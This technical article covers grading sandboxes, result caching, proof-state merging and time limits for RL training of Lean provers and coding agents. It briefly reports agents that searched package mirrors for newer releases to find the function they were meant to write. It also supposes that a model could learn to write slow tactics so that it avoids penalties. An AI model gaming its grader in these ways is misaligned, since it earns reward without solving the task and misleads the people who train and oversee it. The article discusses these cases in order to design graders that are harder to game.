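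Reusing a grading sandbox avoids creating a new one, but changes left over from one grading can affect the next result. Shared Lean processes, which Xin and colleagues criticise, carry the same risk. The usual Git commands for undoing changes restore the project's files, but they don't, for example, remove newly installed packages or stop programs that are still running. Sandman records the packages and running programs when it creates the sandbox, then checks for differences after each grading. If it can't restore the original state, it deletes the sandbox.

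To test the check, Yan and colleagues planted leftovers from earlier gradings. Across 787 gradings, resetting only the project's files led to 64 wrong results, and the full check led to none. The median check takes less than about half a second. How often a sandbox can be reused depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, only 8 of 64,199 checks ended with a fresh sandbox. On SWE-Gym, a larger collection of similar tasks, 24% did, often because the tests had rebuilt files.

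Reusing sandboxes reduced the number created per grading by 29% compared with a warm pool that used each sandbox once. It didn't save resources overall, because sandboxes waiting for their next use also occupy memory and processors. In simulations of eight recorded workloads, creating sandboxes on demand always used the least sandbox time. Sandman does this by default, which looks like the right choice until a team measures its GPUs waiting for sandboxes.

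### When the same patch gets different verdicts

Lean gives the same verdict on a proof wherever it runs, unless it hits a time or memory limit. The results of ordinary software tests can also depend on the network, the number of processor cores, the time zone or the user account. Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference patches for SWE-bench Verified, the fixes written by the projects' own developers, under different combinations of eight such conditions. The verdict changed for 15 patches, 11 because of network access and four because of processor limits. On SWE-Gym, the verdict depended on the conditions for 115 of 2,401 tasks (4.8%).

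If a training run uses the wrong conditions for such a task, even a correct fix fails, and with GRPO the model learns nothing from the task. If the conditions vary between sandboxes, the model may be rewarded because its code happened to run on the right machine.

Tests can also be too lenient. For two of the 500 tasks, the official tests passed when the patch was empty. Amazon had already trained on both, and stricter tests showed that 19–23% of the accepted attempts at them were wrong. Before training on any task, Sandman's users now check that the reference patch passes twice and an empty patch fails twice. This takes 4 to 8 minutes of sandbox time per task.

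The type of sandbox can also affect grading results. Yuan and colleagues graded the same patches in containers and in restricted processes. In the processes, 7 more of one model's patches passed, and 11 more of another's. Yuan and colleagues trace all 18 to known problems with their set-up. For some tasks, they had ignored tests they couldn't get to work.

A sandbox's actual conditions may differ from the declared ones, so declaring the right ones isn't enough. In one of Amazon's checks, six sandboxes were labeled as having no internet access, but all six could reach it. A program inside each grading sandbox now checks the network, processor limits, memory and other settings before the tests run.

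Network access is the hardest condition to set. Blocking it breaks some correct patches, but leaving it open lets a model look up the answer. DeepSeek's agents searched package mirrors, which are local copies of public software collections, and installed newer releases of a project, looking for the function they were supposed to write. DSec therefore sets network permissions separately for each task and can change them between stages. A sandbox might have access to a package mirror while it installs the project's dependencies and lose that access before the model starts work.

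## Reusing earlier results instead of calling again

A stored result can replace a new call only if the new call would return the same answer. So everything that affects the answer has to match, including things that aren't in the request.

Results are easiest to reuse when the call checks a complete Lean file. The result depends on the file's text, the exact versions of Lean and the libraries, the time and memory limits, and the tests the checker applies. A cache can combine all of these into a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever its input changes, and store the result under it. Timeouts are less safe to reuse because they also depend on how busy the machine was. A file that runs its own programs during elaboration could also read the clock, so its result could change between runs, but ordinary proofs don't do this.

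### Keys that are too strict or too loose

If a cache key includes irrelevant information, work gets repeated unnecessarily. In *Coarseness of Mathlib.Cache*, Nawrocki (2023) reports almost never being able to reuse Mathlib's precompiled files, because every file's key included a hash of the project's settings. Changing the version of an unrelated documentation tool therefore changed every key.

A cache can return wrong answers if its keys leave out something that affects the result. Collares (2023), in *lean-pr-testing and cache*, pointed out that developers update some test releases of Lean in place, so the same version name can refer to different compilers. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a more serious case, in a proof that took about 478,000 processor-hours and relied on compiled checking programs whose results Lean accepted without a kernel check.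 Lean found these programs by name and did not test whether they matched the current definitions. When the researchers left an outdated version of a toy checker in place, Lean accepted a proof of `False`. They now store each compiled checker in a directory named after a hash of its contents.

Lean's build tool, Lake, can also look up results by content, using a table that maps hashes of inputs to hashes of outputs. By default, the table applies to only one type of platform (*Lake.Config.Cache* documentation). Exact reuse can save a lot of time in large builds. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of a Lean archive for the Riemann hypothesis, reports stopping a build after 19 hours to add memory and then resuming it without repeating any work.

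Caching whole-file verdicts probably helps much less in training, because long proofs rarely repeat exactly. If two attempts had a 50% chance of matching at each of ten tactics, they would be identical about one time in a thousand. Single tactics repeat far more often, so a step-level search can reuse more results.

### The same tactic on the same proof state

If the model proposes a tactic that the search program has already run on the same state, the program can reuse the earlier result instead of calling Lean again. If two different tactics lead to the same new state, Lean has to run both, but the program can merge the duplicates and search onward from that state only once. Merging can save more calls, because it removes every later call that the duplicate would have caused.

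*HOList* (2019), an environment for training provers on HOL Light, already merged identical subgoals from different tactics into one node of the search graph. *3D-Prover* (Lamont, Norrish and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is useful, with an example in which several of the model's tactics for a goal lead to the same state. About 75% of tactics in its tests ended in an error, so duplicates used up some of the few calls that worked.

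Two states count as equal only if their goals and assumptions match, but the details vary between systems. *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) presents ViaLean, a prover that can run without a language model and uses one of the more careful definitions of equality.

| System | What has to match | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| LeanDojo | the printed text of the whole state | anything Lean doesn't print |
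| Aristotle | goals, assumptions and variable names | – |
| AlphaProof | goals and assumptions | names and order of assumptions |
| NanoProof, when looking for cycles | the text of the goals | goal names, order of goals, spacing |
| ViaLean | goals and assumptions, in order, with any assigned values | names |

Different goals can look the same when printed. Lean normally prints the goal 2 / 3 * 3 = 2 the same way for natural numbers and for rational numbers, so LeanDojo would treat the two states as equal. But the goal is true for rationals and false for natural numbers, where division rounds down and 2 / 3 is 0. Such a coincidence should be rare within a search for one theorem.

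The values assigned to variables matter for a similar reason. The goal *x* = 5 is trivial if *x* is defined as 5, but has no proof if *x* is an arbitrary number.

Whether names matter depends on what the program reuses. In the first section's example, `rcases h with hpos | hneg` and `rcases h with h1 | h2` lead to the same mathematical situation. But the next tactic, `norm_num [hpos]`, works only in the first version, because `hpos` doesn't exist in the second. A program that stores tactics as text must either require the names to match, as *Aristotle* does, or translate them. AlphaProof avoids the problem by merging tactics as soon as it has run them. When several tactics sampled at one state have the same result, it keeps only one, chosen based on text length and running time (Hubert and colleagues). The search then continues with the names in the state that tactic produced.

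ViaLean finds candidate matches with a 64-bit hash and then compares the full states, because two different states can share a hash. With a billion stored states, the chance of at least one such collision would be about 3%.

### Goals that share a variable

A result for one goal can't always be reused for another that looks the same. In the earlier proof of 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, one goal was ?z ≤ 5, with ?z not yet chosen. Suppose another branch contains ?w ≤ 5, which differs only in the placeholder's name. In the first branch, ?z must also satisfy 2 ≤ ?z, so 3 works. If ?w must also satisfy 4 ≤ ?w, reusing 3 would leave the false goal 4 ≤ 3. The program therefore has to compare all the goals that share a placeholder as one unit.

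Independent goals should be kept separate because this creates more opportunities for reuse, which *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) gives as one reason for splitting them. *Zippy* (2025), which describes a framework for building proof searches, notes that keeping independent goals in one list also makes the search try the same steps in different orders.

Suppose four independent goals each need one tactic, and the search tries every order. Without merging equal states, the search makes 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 calls. Merging them leaves 16 states (one for each set of closed goals) and 32 calls. Splitting the goals and solving each one separately takes four calls.

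### What merging costs and how it can fail

Merging turns the search tree into a graph, and a graph can contain loops. If goal A leads to goal B and B leads back to A, neither has a proof yet, so the program must ensure that a finished proof contains no loop. Updating a graph can also take longer than updating a tree, because one state may have many parents. Harmonic's *Aristotle* reports that this was not a bottleneck in practice.

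A bigger difficulty is that the same tactic can give different results on equal states. The tactic `aesop`, for example, uses global data that isn't part of the proof state. Harmonic's team says it could work around this but doesn't explain how. Timeouts cause a similar problem, as they do for whole files. Xu records timeouts separately from other failures, so a search program could retry only the timeouts.

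A wrong merge should not cause a false theorem to be accepted as long as Lean checks the finished proof from the beginning, as AlphaProof's developers require. It can still waste time or hide a proof that the search would otherwise have found. A wrong entry in a cache of final verdicts does more harm, because training uses the verdict directly as a reward.

The practical savings from merging are less clear. ViaLean solved 122 of the 244 miniF2F test problems without a language model, but it combines merging with several other techniques. Xu describes an experiment that would help separate their effects but gives no results from it.

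### Why a sandbox needs more than the command

A coding agent often reads a file, edits it and reads it again. The command `cat foo.py`, which prints the file, is the same both times, but the second output should include the edit. A cache that stores results by command alone would return the old text. The model might then repeat an edit that had already worked, and training would reward or penalise it for acting on false information.

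*TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) compares sandboxes by their call histories to find results it can reuse. Two sandboxes that start from the same image and run the same calls in the same order should end up in the same state. Comparing their full contents, as a search program compares proof states, would be slow because a sandbox can contain gigabytes of files as well as running programs. Comparing histories misses some reusable results, since different histories can also lead to the same state.

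TVCACHE keeps one tree of calls for each training task. Each node stores a call, its result and sometimes a snapshot of the sandbox just after the call. When a rollout makes a new call, the cache looks for the longest stored sequence that matches the rollout's history from the beginning. If the match includes the new call, the cache returns the stored result. Otherwise it forks (copies) the snapshot at the end of the match and runs the remaining calls in the copy. Poiroux's experimental REPL similarly reuses the unchanged beginning of a Lean file.

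### Three rollouts of one task

Suppose that three rollouts work on the same bug. Installing the libraries takes 40 seconds, running the tests takes 30, and reading or editing a file takes 0.1. After all three, the tree looks like this:

```text
install libraries            40 s    snapshot
├─ read foo.py               0.1 s
│  └─ edit A                 0.1 s
│     └─ read foo.py         0.1 s
│        └─ run tests        30 s    snapshot
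└─ edit B                    0.1 s
   └─ run tests              30 s    snapshot
```

Rollout 1 has to run all five calls in the upper branch, which takes 70.3 seconds. The two reads of `foo.py` have separate entries because they have different histories.

Rollout 2 makes the same five calls and gets every result from the tree. Rollout 3 installs the libraries and then makes edit B, which is new. The cache copies the snapshot from after the installation, and the rollout runs its edit and tests in the copy, which takes 30.1 seconds. The three rollouts therefore run about 100 seconds of commands instead of 211, not counting snapshot time.

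This assumes that rollout 1 is ahead of the others. If all three start together, no stored result exists yet, and each may have to install the libraries itself. The trees also persist between passes through the training tasks, so more calls match stored results in later passes. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, hit rates rose during training.

### When to take a snapshot

TVCACHE takes a snapshot after a call only if the call took longer to run than saving and restoring the sandbox would. If saving and restoring take 5 seconds in total, TVCACHE takes snapshots in the example after the installation and the tests, but not after the reads and edits.

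This simple rule can cause long reruns. Suppose rollout 3 had read `foo.py` before making edit B. The longest match would then end at the read, which has no snapshot. According to Kumar and colleagues, the cache in that case runs the whole history again in a new sandbox, including the 40-second installation. Restoring the snapshot one step earlier and repeating only the read would take 0.1 seconds plus the restore time. The rule is also applied to each call separately, so a series of fifty one-second commands would never get a snapshot, although repeating all of them takes 50 seconds.

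Copying a snapshot takes time too, so TVCACHE prepares copies in the background. It also starts fresh sandboxes for the next training step while the current one is running. To limit memory use, it deletes parts of the tree that seem unlikely to be useful again.

### What TVCACHE achieved

Kumar and colleagues trained models on terminal tasks, database queries and questions about videos. Tool calls took between 7% and 43% of the average rollout's time.

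| Workload | Tool calls' share of rollout time | Average hit rate | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 43% | 14–25% | median call 3.4–6.9 times faster |
| Database queries | 7% | 33% | 8.7 times faster per hit |
| Questions about videos | 12% | 64% | a third as many tokens from OpenAI's models |

The largest speedup, from 18.68 to 2.70 seconds per call, came with the lowest hit rate, 14.2%. The speedup was smallest where the hit rate on the terminal tasks was highest, at 25.3%. If the cache answers 14% of calls instantly and those calls are of average length, total time falls by only 14%, so most of the gain must have another source. Kumar and colleagues say in an appendix that it comes from preparing sandboxes in advance. A team could keep such a warm pool without storing any results.

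For database queries, a cache hit took 6.5 milliseconds and an ordinary call took 56.6. About a third of calls were hits, so the average call took 0.33 × 6.5 + 0.67 × 56.6, or about 40 milliseconds, a speedup of about 1.4 times. Kumar and colleagues give an expected speedup of 2.9 times because they multiply the speedup per hit by the hit rate, which leaves out the two thirds of calls that still take the full time. Database calls took 7% of rollout time, so caching them shortens the average rollout by about 2%.

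The video workload had the most hits, with rates of up to 74% in a single pass. However, the two calls that hit most often load and prepare the video, which every rollout must do first. These took almost no time because the researchers had processed all the videos beforehand. The slowest tool, which answers questions about objects in the video, had one of the lowest hit rates. Its argument is a question in ordinary language, so a small change in wording makes it a different call. The clearest gain was in caption calls, which take only segment numbers as arguments. Reusing captions cut the number of tokens bought from OpenAI to a third.

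On one server, 95% of lookups took at most 3.3 milliseconds at 256 requests per second. At 512 requests per second, the server was overloaded and some lookups took more than a second. Splitting the tasks among 16 servers solved this, because the tasks' trees are independent. A lookup can still take longer than running a trivial command in a fast sandbox; Sandman ran one in about 2 milliseconds.

### When the same history gives a different result

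Kumar and colleagues describe TVCACHE as exact, and rewards during training with it closely matched those of runs without it. But their proof of correctness makes two assumptions, one of which is that a call's output depends only on its arguments and the state of the sandbox.

The same call can return a different result later if it depends on the clock or the network. A test that compares a date with today's may pass in the first week of training and fail in the second. Installing a package without a fixed version may fetch a newer release the next day, but the cache would keep returning the old result.

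Caching also causes problems when results are random, as some are in the paper's video workload, where several tools call a language model. If the cache stores a bad caption, every rollout that makes the same call gets it, whereas generating a new caption each time would limit the error to one rollout. Likewise, if a test fails at random 10% of the time and the first run fails, every later rollout with the same history gets that failure. The average failure rate across many tasks stays the same, but the errors now affect whole groups of rollouts.

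Background programs cause a further problem. If one call starts a build and the next inspects its output, the result depends on how much time passed between the calls. Snapshots can also lose these programs. For the terminal tasks, TVCACHE copies a sandbox with Docker's `commit` command, which saves files but not running processes, and then restores the environment variables and working directory. If a rollout resumed from such a copy, a database started earlier would no longer be running.

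The second assumption is that developers correctly label which tools are harmless, meaning that they don't change the sandbox. TVCACHE leaves out calls to these tools when it compares histories, so two rollouts that request the same captions in a different order can share results. This works well for a short list of known tools, but a wrong label makes the cache treat different sandboxes as the same. For example, a developer might label a test command as harmless because it produces a report, when it also rebuilds files that later commands use. By default, TVCACHE treats every call as changing the sandbox, which is the right choice for arbitrary terminal commands.

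A team can look for such errors by rerunning a random sample of hits and comparing the outputs. The matrix multiplication project did a similar check on its compiled checkers. The researchers selected 744 batches, about 1% of the total, and re-evaluated 382 of them with Lean's interpreter, which does not use the compiled library. They mostly chose smaller batches because the interpreter is 45 to 200 times slower. Repeating a cached tool call takes only as long as the original call, so rerunning 1% of hits would use up about 1% of the time that the hits save.

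## How long to wait for a verdict

A timeout doesn't settle whether a proof is correct, but training systems need a time limit because a looping tactic could otherwise occupy a worker forever. Ren and Li list limits for published systems that range from 2 seconds per call in Magnushammer, an Isabelle system, to 300 seconds in DeepSeek-Prover.

A time limit mainly helps by capping how long the slowest check in a batch can run. In the first section's example, one slow proof kept the batch running for at least 60 seconds. A 20-second limit would reduce that minimum to 20 seconds.

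The time limit also affects what the model learns. Suppose two of eight attempts at a theorem are correct, but one takes 10 seconds to check and the other takes 90. If Lean finishes both checks, GRPO gives each proof a score of about +1.7. With a 60-second limit and timeouts scored as failures, the fast proof gets +2.6 and the slow one gets −0.4, the same as the six wrong proofs. Training then makes the slow proof less likely, even though it is correct.

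Favoring fast proofs can be useful because they take less time to check in every later batch. But the model may be unable to find fast proofs for some theorems, and it never gets a reward for those theorems.

### Seconds and heartbeats

A wall-clock limit stops a check after a fixed number of seconds. Lean also has its own limit, which it counts in heartbeats. According to The Lean Language Reference, heartbeats are the "small" memory allocations on the current thread, and they make timeouts more consistent across hardware. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Heartbeats*, a thread started by Dorais (2021), that users set the limit in thousands of allocations. The usual limit of 200,000 therefore allows 200 million. For comparison, Mathlib's documentation gives a count of about 51 for a proof that 42 = 6 × 7.

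Heartbeat counts are very repeatable. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (Cheng, 2026) describes an entry in a competition that scores proofs partly by heartbeats. Two sets of measurements of the 60 reference proofs, from different machines, differed by at most 0.09% on any problem. At a limit of 200,000 heartbeats, a difference that large could change the verdict only for a proof within about 180 heartbeats of the limit.

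However, a heartbeat limit can't replace a time limit. Lean restarts the count at each command, so a file with ten lemmas can use ten times the limit. The limit also takes effect only when the running code checks it. Ullrich notes in *Execute monad with timeout*, a discussion started by Aniva (2024), that Lean's basic functions check it often enough, but a custom tactic might not. Code that allocates little memory also uses few heartbeats, however long it runs. De Moura points out that a program can even fill the memory while using few heartbeats, if it allocates a few very large arrays.

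A proof file can also change its own heartbeat limit. Kim and Yun's sample training prompt contains the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, which turns the limit off and leaves only their 15-second timeout. A system that relies on heartbeats therefore has to control this setting itself.

Several systems limit both heartbeats and elapsed time. The test harness in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of how provers use error messages, allows 400,000 heartbeats and 120 seconds. Milikic and colleagues allowed 800,000 heartbeats and 180 seconds per command when they collected their benchmark.

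### How a busy machine changes the verdict

Whether a proof finishes within a wall-clock limit depends on the machine as well as the proof. When Xin and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests on eight cores from 8 to 16, throughput stayed the same, so the average request took twice as long. Under that load, a proof that normally takes 10 seconds would take about 20 and fail a 15-second limit, even though its heartbeat count would hardly change.

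The number of timeouts did not change in that test, but the limit was 150 seconds and very few proofs came near it. A tight limit leaves much less margin for slow checks. Running one worker per core also helps prevent timeouts, if the clock starts when a worker picks up the proof. If it started when the request arrived, a 60-second limit would reject most of a batch that takes seven minutes to check, because most proofs would time out in the queue.

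Benchmarks for coding agents have the same problem. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest machine resources. Leading models often differ by less than that on such benchmarks.

### Training with limits from 5 to 30 seconds

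Kim and Yun trained the prover STP with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per proof and tested each version on miniF2F and ProofNet. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often took longer than that, so too few attempts earned a reward. The other three limits did much better. The 15-second limit gave the best overall balance, and 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30.

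They attribute this to the shorter limit discarding overly complex proofs, which teaches the model to write short, standard ones. They suspect these generalise better. They expect the effect to be strong in their experiment because the model writes only Lean code, without any reasoning in words, and its longer outputs are slower to check and more likely to contain errors.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out several others, including chance. Repeated tests of the paper's other models had standard deviations of up to one point, enough to hide or create a small difference between the results at 15 and 30 seconds.

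The limit also changes the rewards for wrong proofs. Tactics in a rejected proof get a small penalty, but those in a timed-out proof get zero reward. A wrong proof that takes 20 seconds to check is penalized under the 30-second limit but not under the 15-second one. This difference, rather than a preference for short proofs, could explain part of the better result at 15 seconds.

A third possibility is that the final test also had a short time limit. A model that had learned to write fast proofs would then score higher even if it was no better at finding correct ones. Kim and Yun describe the 15-second limit as part of training and don't give a separate one for evaluation.

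To test the explanation, one could check every attempt with a long time limit and then withhold the reward from correct proofs that took more than 15 seconds. Wrong proofs would get the same penalties in both arms, so any remaining difference would come from the preference for fast proofs.

The best time limit also depends on the prover. Kim and Yun capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, while Milikic and colleagues allowed 30,720. This may be why a 13-second limit hurt the EPFL prover, even though 10 to 15 seconds was enough for STP.

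### How many timed-out proofs are correct

Milikic and colleagues measured how many correct proofs a time limit rejects. Of 24,576 attempts by their prover, equal in number to 24 training batches, 870 (3.5%) had timed out. They rechecked those 870 with a limit of 600 seconds.

| Result after up to 600 seconds | Attempts | Share of the 870 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 463 | 53% |
| Invalid | 334 | 38% |
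| Still no verdict | 73 | 8% |

Of the 797 timed-out attempts that later got a verdict, 58.1% were valid, compared with 63.9% of the attempts that finished the first time. A timeout was therefore only weak evidence that a proof was wrong, and scoring it as a failure was a mistake more often than not.

The effect on the whole batch is smaller, because about 15,000 attempts had already passed. The limit rejected roughly 3% of all correct proofs. These losses are probably uneven, because theorems that need heavy computation will have more timeouts. For such a theorem, the limit could reject every correct attempt in the group, leaving GRPO with no successful proof to learn from.

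The audit doesn't show how much longer the 463 proofs needed. Some may have needed 65 seconds and others 500. Some may have been ordinary proofs that timed out because the machine was busy. The time each recheck took would show whether a slightly longer limit would recover most of them.

These results are compatible with Kim and Yun's, because a time limit can reject many correct proofs and still improve training if the proofs it keeps are better examples. But given the audit's results, short limits can't be defended by claiming that most proofs that time out are wrong.

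### What reward to give a timeout

The systems that state a policy treat timeouts differently.

| System and stage | Limit | What happens to a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Yun, training | 15 s per proof | counts as a failure, with tactic scores of zero |
| Milikic and colleagues, training | 60 s per proof | has a penalty of 0.02 |
| Milikic and colleagues, benchmark collection | 180 s per command | gets no label |
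| Milikic and colleagues, final test | 180 s per proof | doesn't count as a solution |

In GRPO, giving a timed-out attempt a reward of zero usually penalizes it. Wrong proofs also get zero, so the timed-out attempt receives the same negative score as a wrong one whenever another attempt in the group succeeds.

A small penalty for timing out can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight attempts are wrong and receive zero, while the eighth times out and receives −0.02. The timed-out attempt then gets a score of −2.6 and each wrong one gets +0.4. Training would make the wrong attempts more likely and the timed-out attempt, which may be correct, less likely. Without the penalty, all eight rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect on training.

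A timeout is neutral only if the training program leaves it out when computing the mean and standard deviation. If two attempts are accepted, five are rejected and one times out, the program would compute both from the other seven. The accepted attempts would score about +1.6, the rejected ones about −0.6, and the timed-out one would get zero.

The drawback is that a timeout then scores better than a wrong proof. A model that can't solve a problem could learn to write slow tactics to avoid the negative score. These tactics would also fill the worker pool with checks that run to the time limit. A team that tries this should check whether the share of timeouts rises during training.

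The closest published example of treating timeouts neutrally is the benchmark collection by Milikic and colleagues, which excludes them from the labelled data. For training, their hybrid reward gives timeouts a predicted verdict instead. Their evaluator accepted 371 (80.1%) of the 463 valid proofs from the audit, so it could recover most of the lost rewards, but it is unknown how many of the 334 invalid proofs it also accepted.

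Heartbeat timeouts need separate handling because Lean reports them as ordinary errors. Robert (2025), in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, quotes a typical message, which begins with "tactic 'simp' failed" and mentions the heartbeat limit only on the next line. A program that counts every error as a failure will label the proof invalid, even if it treats wall-clock timeouts as neutral. It has to check the message for "(deterministic) timeout" to distinguish heartbeat timeouts from other errors.

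If a worker crashes or the network drops a request, the proof may not be the cause. AXLE and the harness in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* both retry such requests automatically.

### Separate limits for tactics and proofs

A single limit for the whole proof treats 40 one-second tactics the same as one tactic that loops for 40 seconds. With limits of 5 seconds per tactic and 60 seconds per proof, the first proof would pass and the second would fail after 5 seconds. The timeout would also identify the tactic responsible, which is useful for step-level rewards. However, a per-tactic limit rejects any proof that relies on one long calculation.

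Isabelle systems commonly use separate time limits. Thor, for example, had one for each step and another for the whole search. Isabelle Pool Server lets the client choose the limit for each call. Its replies distinguish timeouts from other failures, and the server removes the text that timed out so the client can try something else. Even a simple mistake can use up the full time. In Ren and Li's test of 197 proofs with a deliberately undefined fact name, 13 ran until the limit instead of failing at once.

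Short time limits on tactics also save memory. The rewriting loops typically left 7 gigabytes in an Isabelle process after 120 seconds, but only 1.2 gigabytes after 30 seconds.

Limits on single tactics have been harder to enforce in Lean. When Yang (2023) asked about them in *How to set tactic timeout in Lean 4?*, the Lean developer Mario Carneiro replied that Lean 4 had no equivalent of Lean 3's `try_for` and that programs couldn't reliably catch a heartbeat timeout. In *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0*, Qian (2024) describes a test program that gave each case 51,200 heartbeats. After a timeout, it went on to the next case in the older version but stopped in the newer one. A step-level search can avoid this by timing each call from outside the Lean process, but it may then have to kill the process and lose its proof states.

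### A second, longer pass

Another option is to check everything with a short time limit, then recheck only the timeouts with a longer one. The audit by Milikic and colleagues did this, but only after the fact. Its numbers give an idea of how much time a second pass would take during training.

An average batch of 1,024 attempts had 36 timeouts, and rechecking them with a 600-second limit would find about 19 correct proofs. The 64 workers could run all 36 rechecks at once, but about three per batch would still have no verdict after 600 seconds, so the second pass would nearly always take the full ten minutes. This would increase the time to score a batch from 7 minutes to 17.

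The second pass could instead run while the GPUs update the model and generate the next batch. In the EPFL set-up this takes about 630 seconds, during which the Lean workers are idle. The verdicts would arrive too late for the current update, but the team could save the correct proofs for later supervised training.

A second pass restarts each proof from the beginning, so a proof that needs 70 seconds uses 130 in total if the first pass stopped it at 60. The repeated work adds little when only 3.5% of attempts time out, but it would add much more if the first limit were short enough to stop a third of them.

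### Limits for the final test

A longer limit is easier to justify in the final test, where no GPU has to wait for the result before the next training step. Milikic and colleagues allowed 180 seconds per proof in all their final tests, whatever the limit in training, so a stricter test doesn't explain the lower score of the prover trained with the 13-second limit.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits by first running the tasks with far more time, processor capacity and memory than they should need, then choosing settings that did not change the final scores. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. A team training a Lean prover could do the same with a few thousand of its own model's attempts, and repeat the test as the model improves and its proofs get longer.

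## Step-level or whole-proof search for a given checking budget

A fixed amount of processor time can pay for a few long calls that check whole proofs or for many short calls that run single tactics. If the model writes *k* whole proofs of *n* tactics each, checking them takes

*k*(*h* + *nt*)

seconds of worker time, where *h* is the overhead of one call and *t* is the time Lean needs for one tactic. If a tree search expands *N* proof states and tries *b* tactics at each, its checking takes

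*Nb*(*s* + *t*),

where *s* is the time to restore a state and send the request.

As an example with invented timings, suppose a tactic takes 0.05 seconds, a proof has 20 tactics, a call to a warm process has 0.1 seconds of overhead, and restoring a state takes 0.02 seconds. Checking 32 whole proofs takes 32 × (20 × 0.05 + 0.1), or about 35, worker-seconds in 32 calls. A search with 250 expansions and six tactics at each, like AlphaProof's first attempt at a theorem, takes 1,500 × (0.05 + 0.02) = 105 worker-seconds in 1,500 calls. The search makes about 47 times as many calls but uses about three times as much worker time.

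Small changes to the example can reverse the order.

| Change to the example | Whole proofs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 s | 105 s |
| Restoring a state takes no time | 35 s | 75 s |
| Restoring a state takes 2.4 s, as in Patel's test of saved files | 35 s | 3,675 s |
| Each whole proof needs a cold start of 4 s | 160 s | 105 s |
| The search succeeds after 60 expansions | 35 s | 25 s |
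| All 32 proofs share their first 15 tactics, and the search tries only these proofs | 35 s | 12 s |

A search needs fast restoration to use little worker time, but fast restoration isn't enough here. Even if restoration took no time, the search would have to succeed within about 117 expansions to use less worker time than the 32 whole proofs. Shared beginnings help more, because the search runs them only once.

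Lean usually stops at the first error in a sequence of tactics, so an attempt that fails at tactic *m* takes *h* + *mt* seconds in one call and *m*(*s* + *t*) seconds tactic by tactic. Checking tactic by tactic is faster if *m* is less than *h*/*s*, which is 5 in the example. With a cold start of 4 seconds, *h*/*s* is 200, and checking tactic by tactic is almost always faster.

### Model tokens and waiting

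The formulas don't count the tokens the model generates. If a tactic is about 30 tokens long, the 32 whole proofs take 19,200 tokens and the search takes 45,000. If every attempt fails at its fifth tactic, three quarters of the whole-proof tokens come after the error and are wasted. But if the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each whole proof, the 32 attempts take about 340,000 tokens, more than seven times as many as the search.

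Whole-proof sampling and step-level search also differ in waiting time. With 32 free workers, Lean can check all the whole proofs in parallel in 1.1 seconds. Step-level search has to wait for the results of each expansion, so with six workers it spends at least 250 × 0.07 = 17.5 seconds on Lean calls, plus the time for 250 model calls.

The two kinds of prover also differ in *n*. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) present BFS-Prover-V2, a step-level prover from ByteDance. It solved one competition problem about a recursively defined function with a single call to `simp`, where the whole-proof model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had written more than 2,000 lines. They attribute this to the model's interaction with Lean, which shows it what a powerful tactic can do in each state. Two hand-picked examples don't establish the average difference,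 and a short proof isn't always fast to check. That one `simp` has to unfold the function many times, so it surely takes longer than the 0.05 seconds in the example.

### What the published budgets mean

The budget of a step-level prover is usually a product. *MathAdv* (2026), an evaluation of theorem provers, multiplies the number of independent attempts by the tactics sampled per expansion and the expansions per attempt. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses best-first search, which always expands the highest-scoring state. It allowed 2,048 attempts, with two tactics per expansion and 600 expansions per attempt, or about 2.5 million tactics per problem. For whole proofs, the budget is the number of attempts.

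The table gives scores on the 244 test problems of miniF2F. Most come from comparisons by Xin, Zheng and colleagues and in *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025), the report on the whole-proof model that Kimina Lean Server was built for. The others come from *Hilbert* (2025) and *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the small step-level prover Reaper-1.

| Prover | Parameters | Largest budget per problem | Solved |
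|---|---|---|---|
| **Step-level** | | | |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 7B | 4.9 million tactics | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | 7B | 1.9 million tactics | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | 7B | 2.5 million tactics | 70.8% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | 7B | "accumulative" | 82.4% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | 32B | "accumulative" | 86.1% |
| Reaper-1 | 1.7B | 32 searches of 8,192 simulations | 79.9% |
| **Whole-proof** | | | |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 7B | 102,400 proofs | 60.2% |
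| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 7B | 25,600 proofs | 64.7% |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, distilled | 7B | 1,024 proofs | 70.8% |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 72B | 8,192 proofs | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B | 32 proofs | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B | 8,192 proofs | 82.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32B | 8,192 proofs | 92.2% |

"Accumulative" presumably means that Xin, Zheng and colleagues counted every problem solved over many runs, so these scores can't be matched to an amount of checking.

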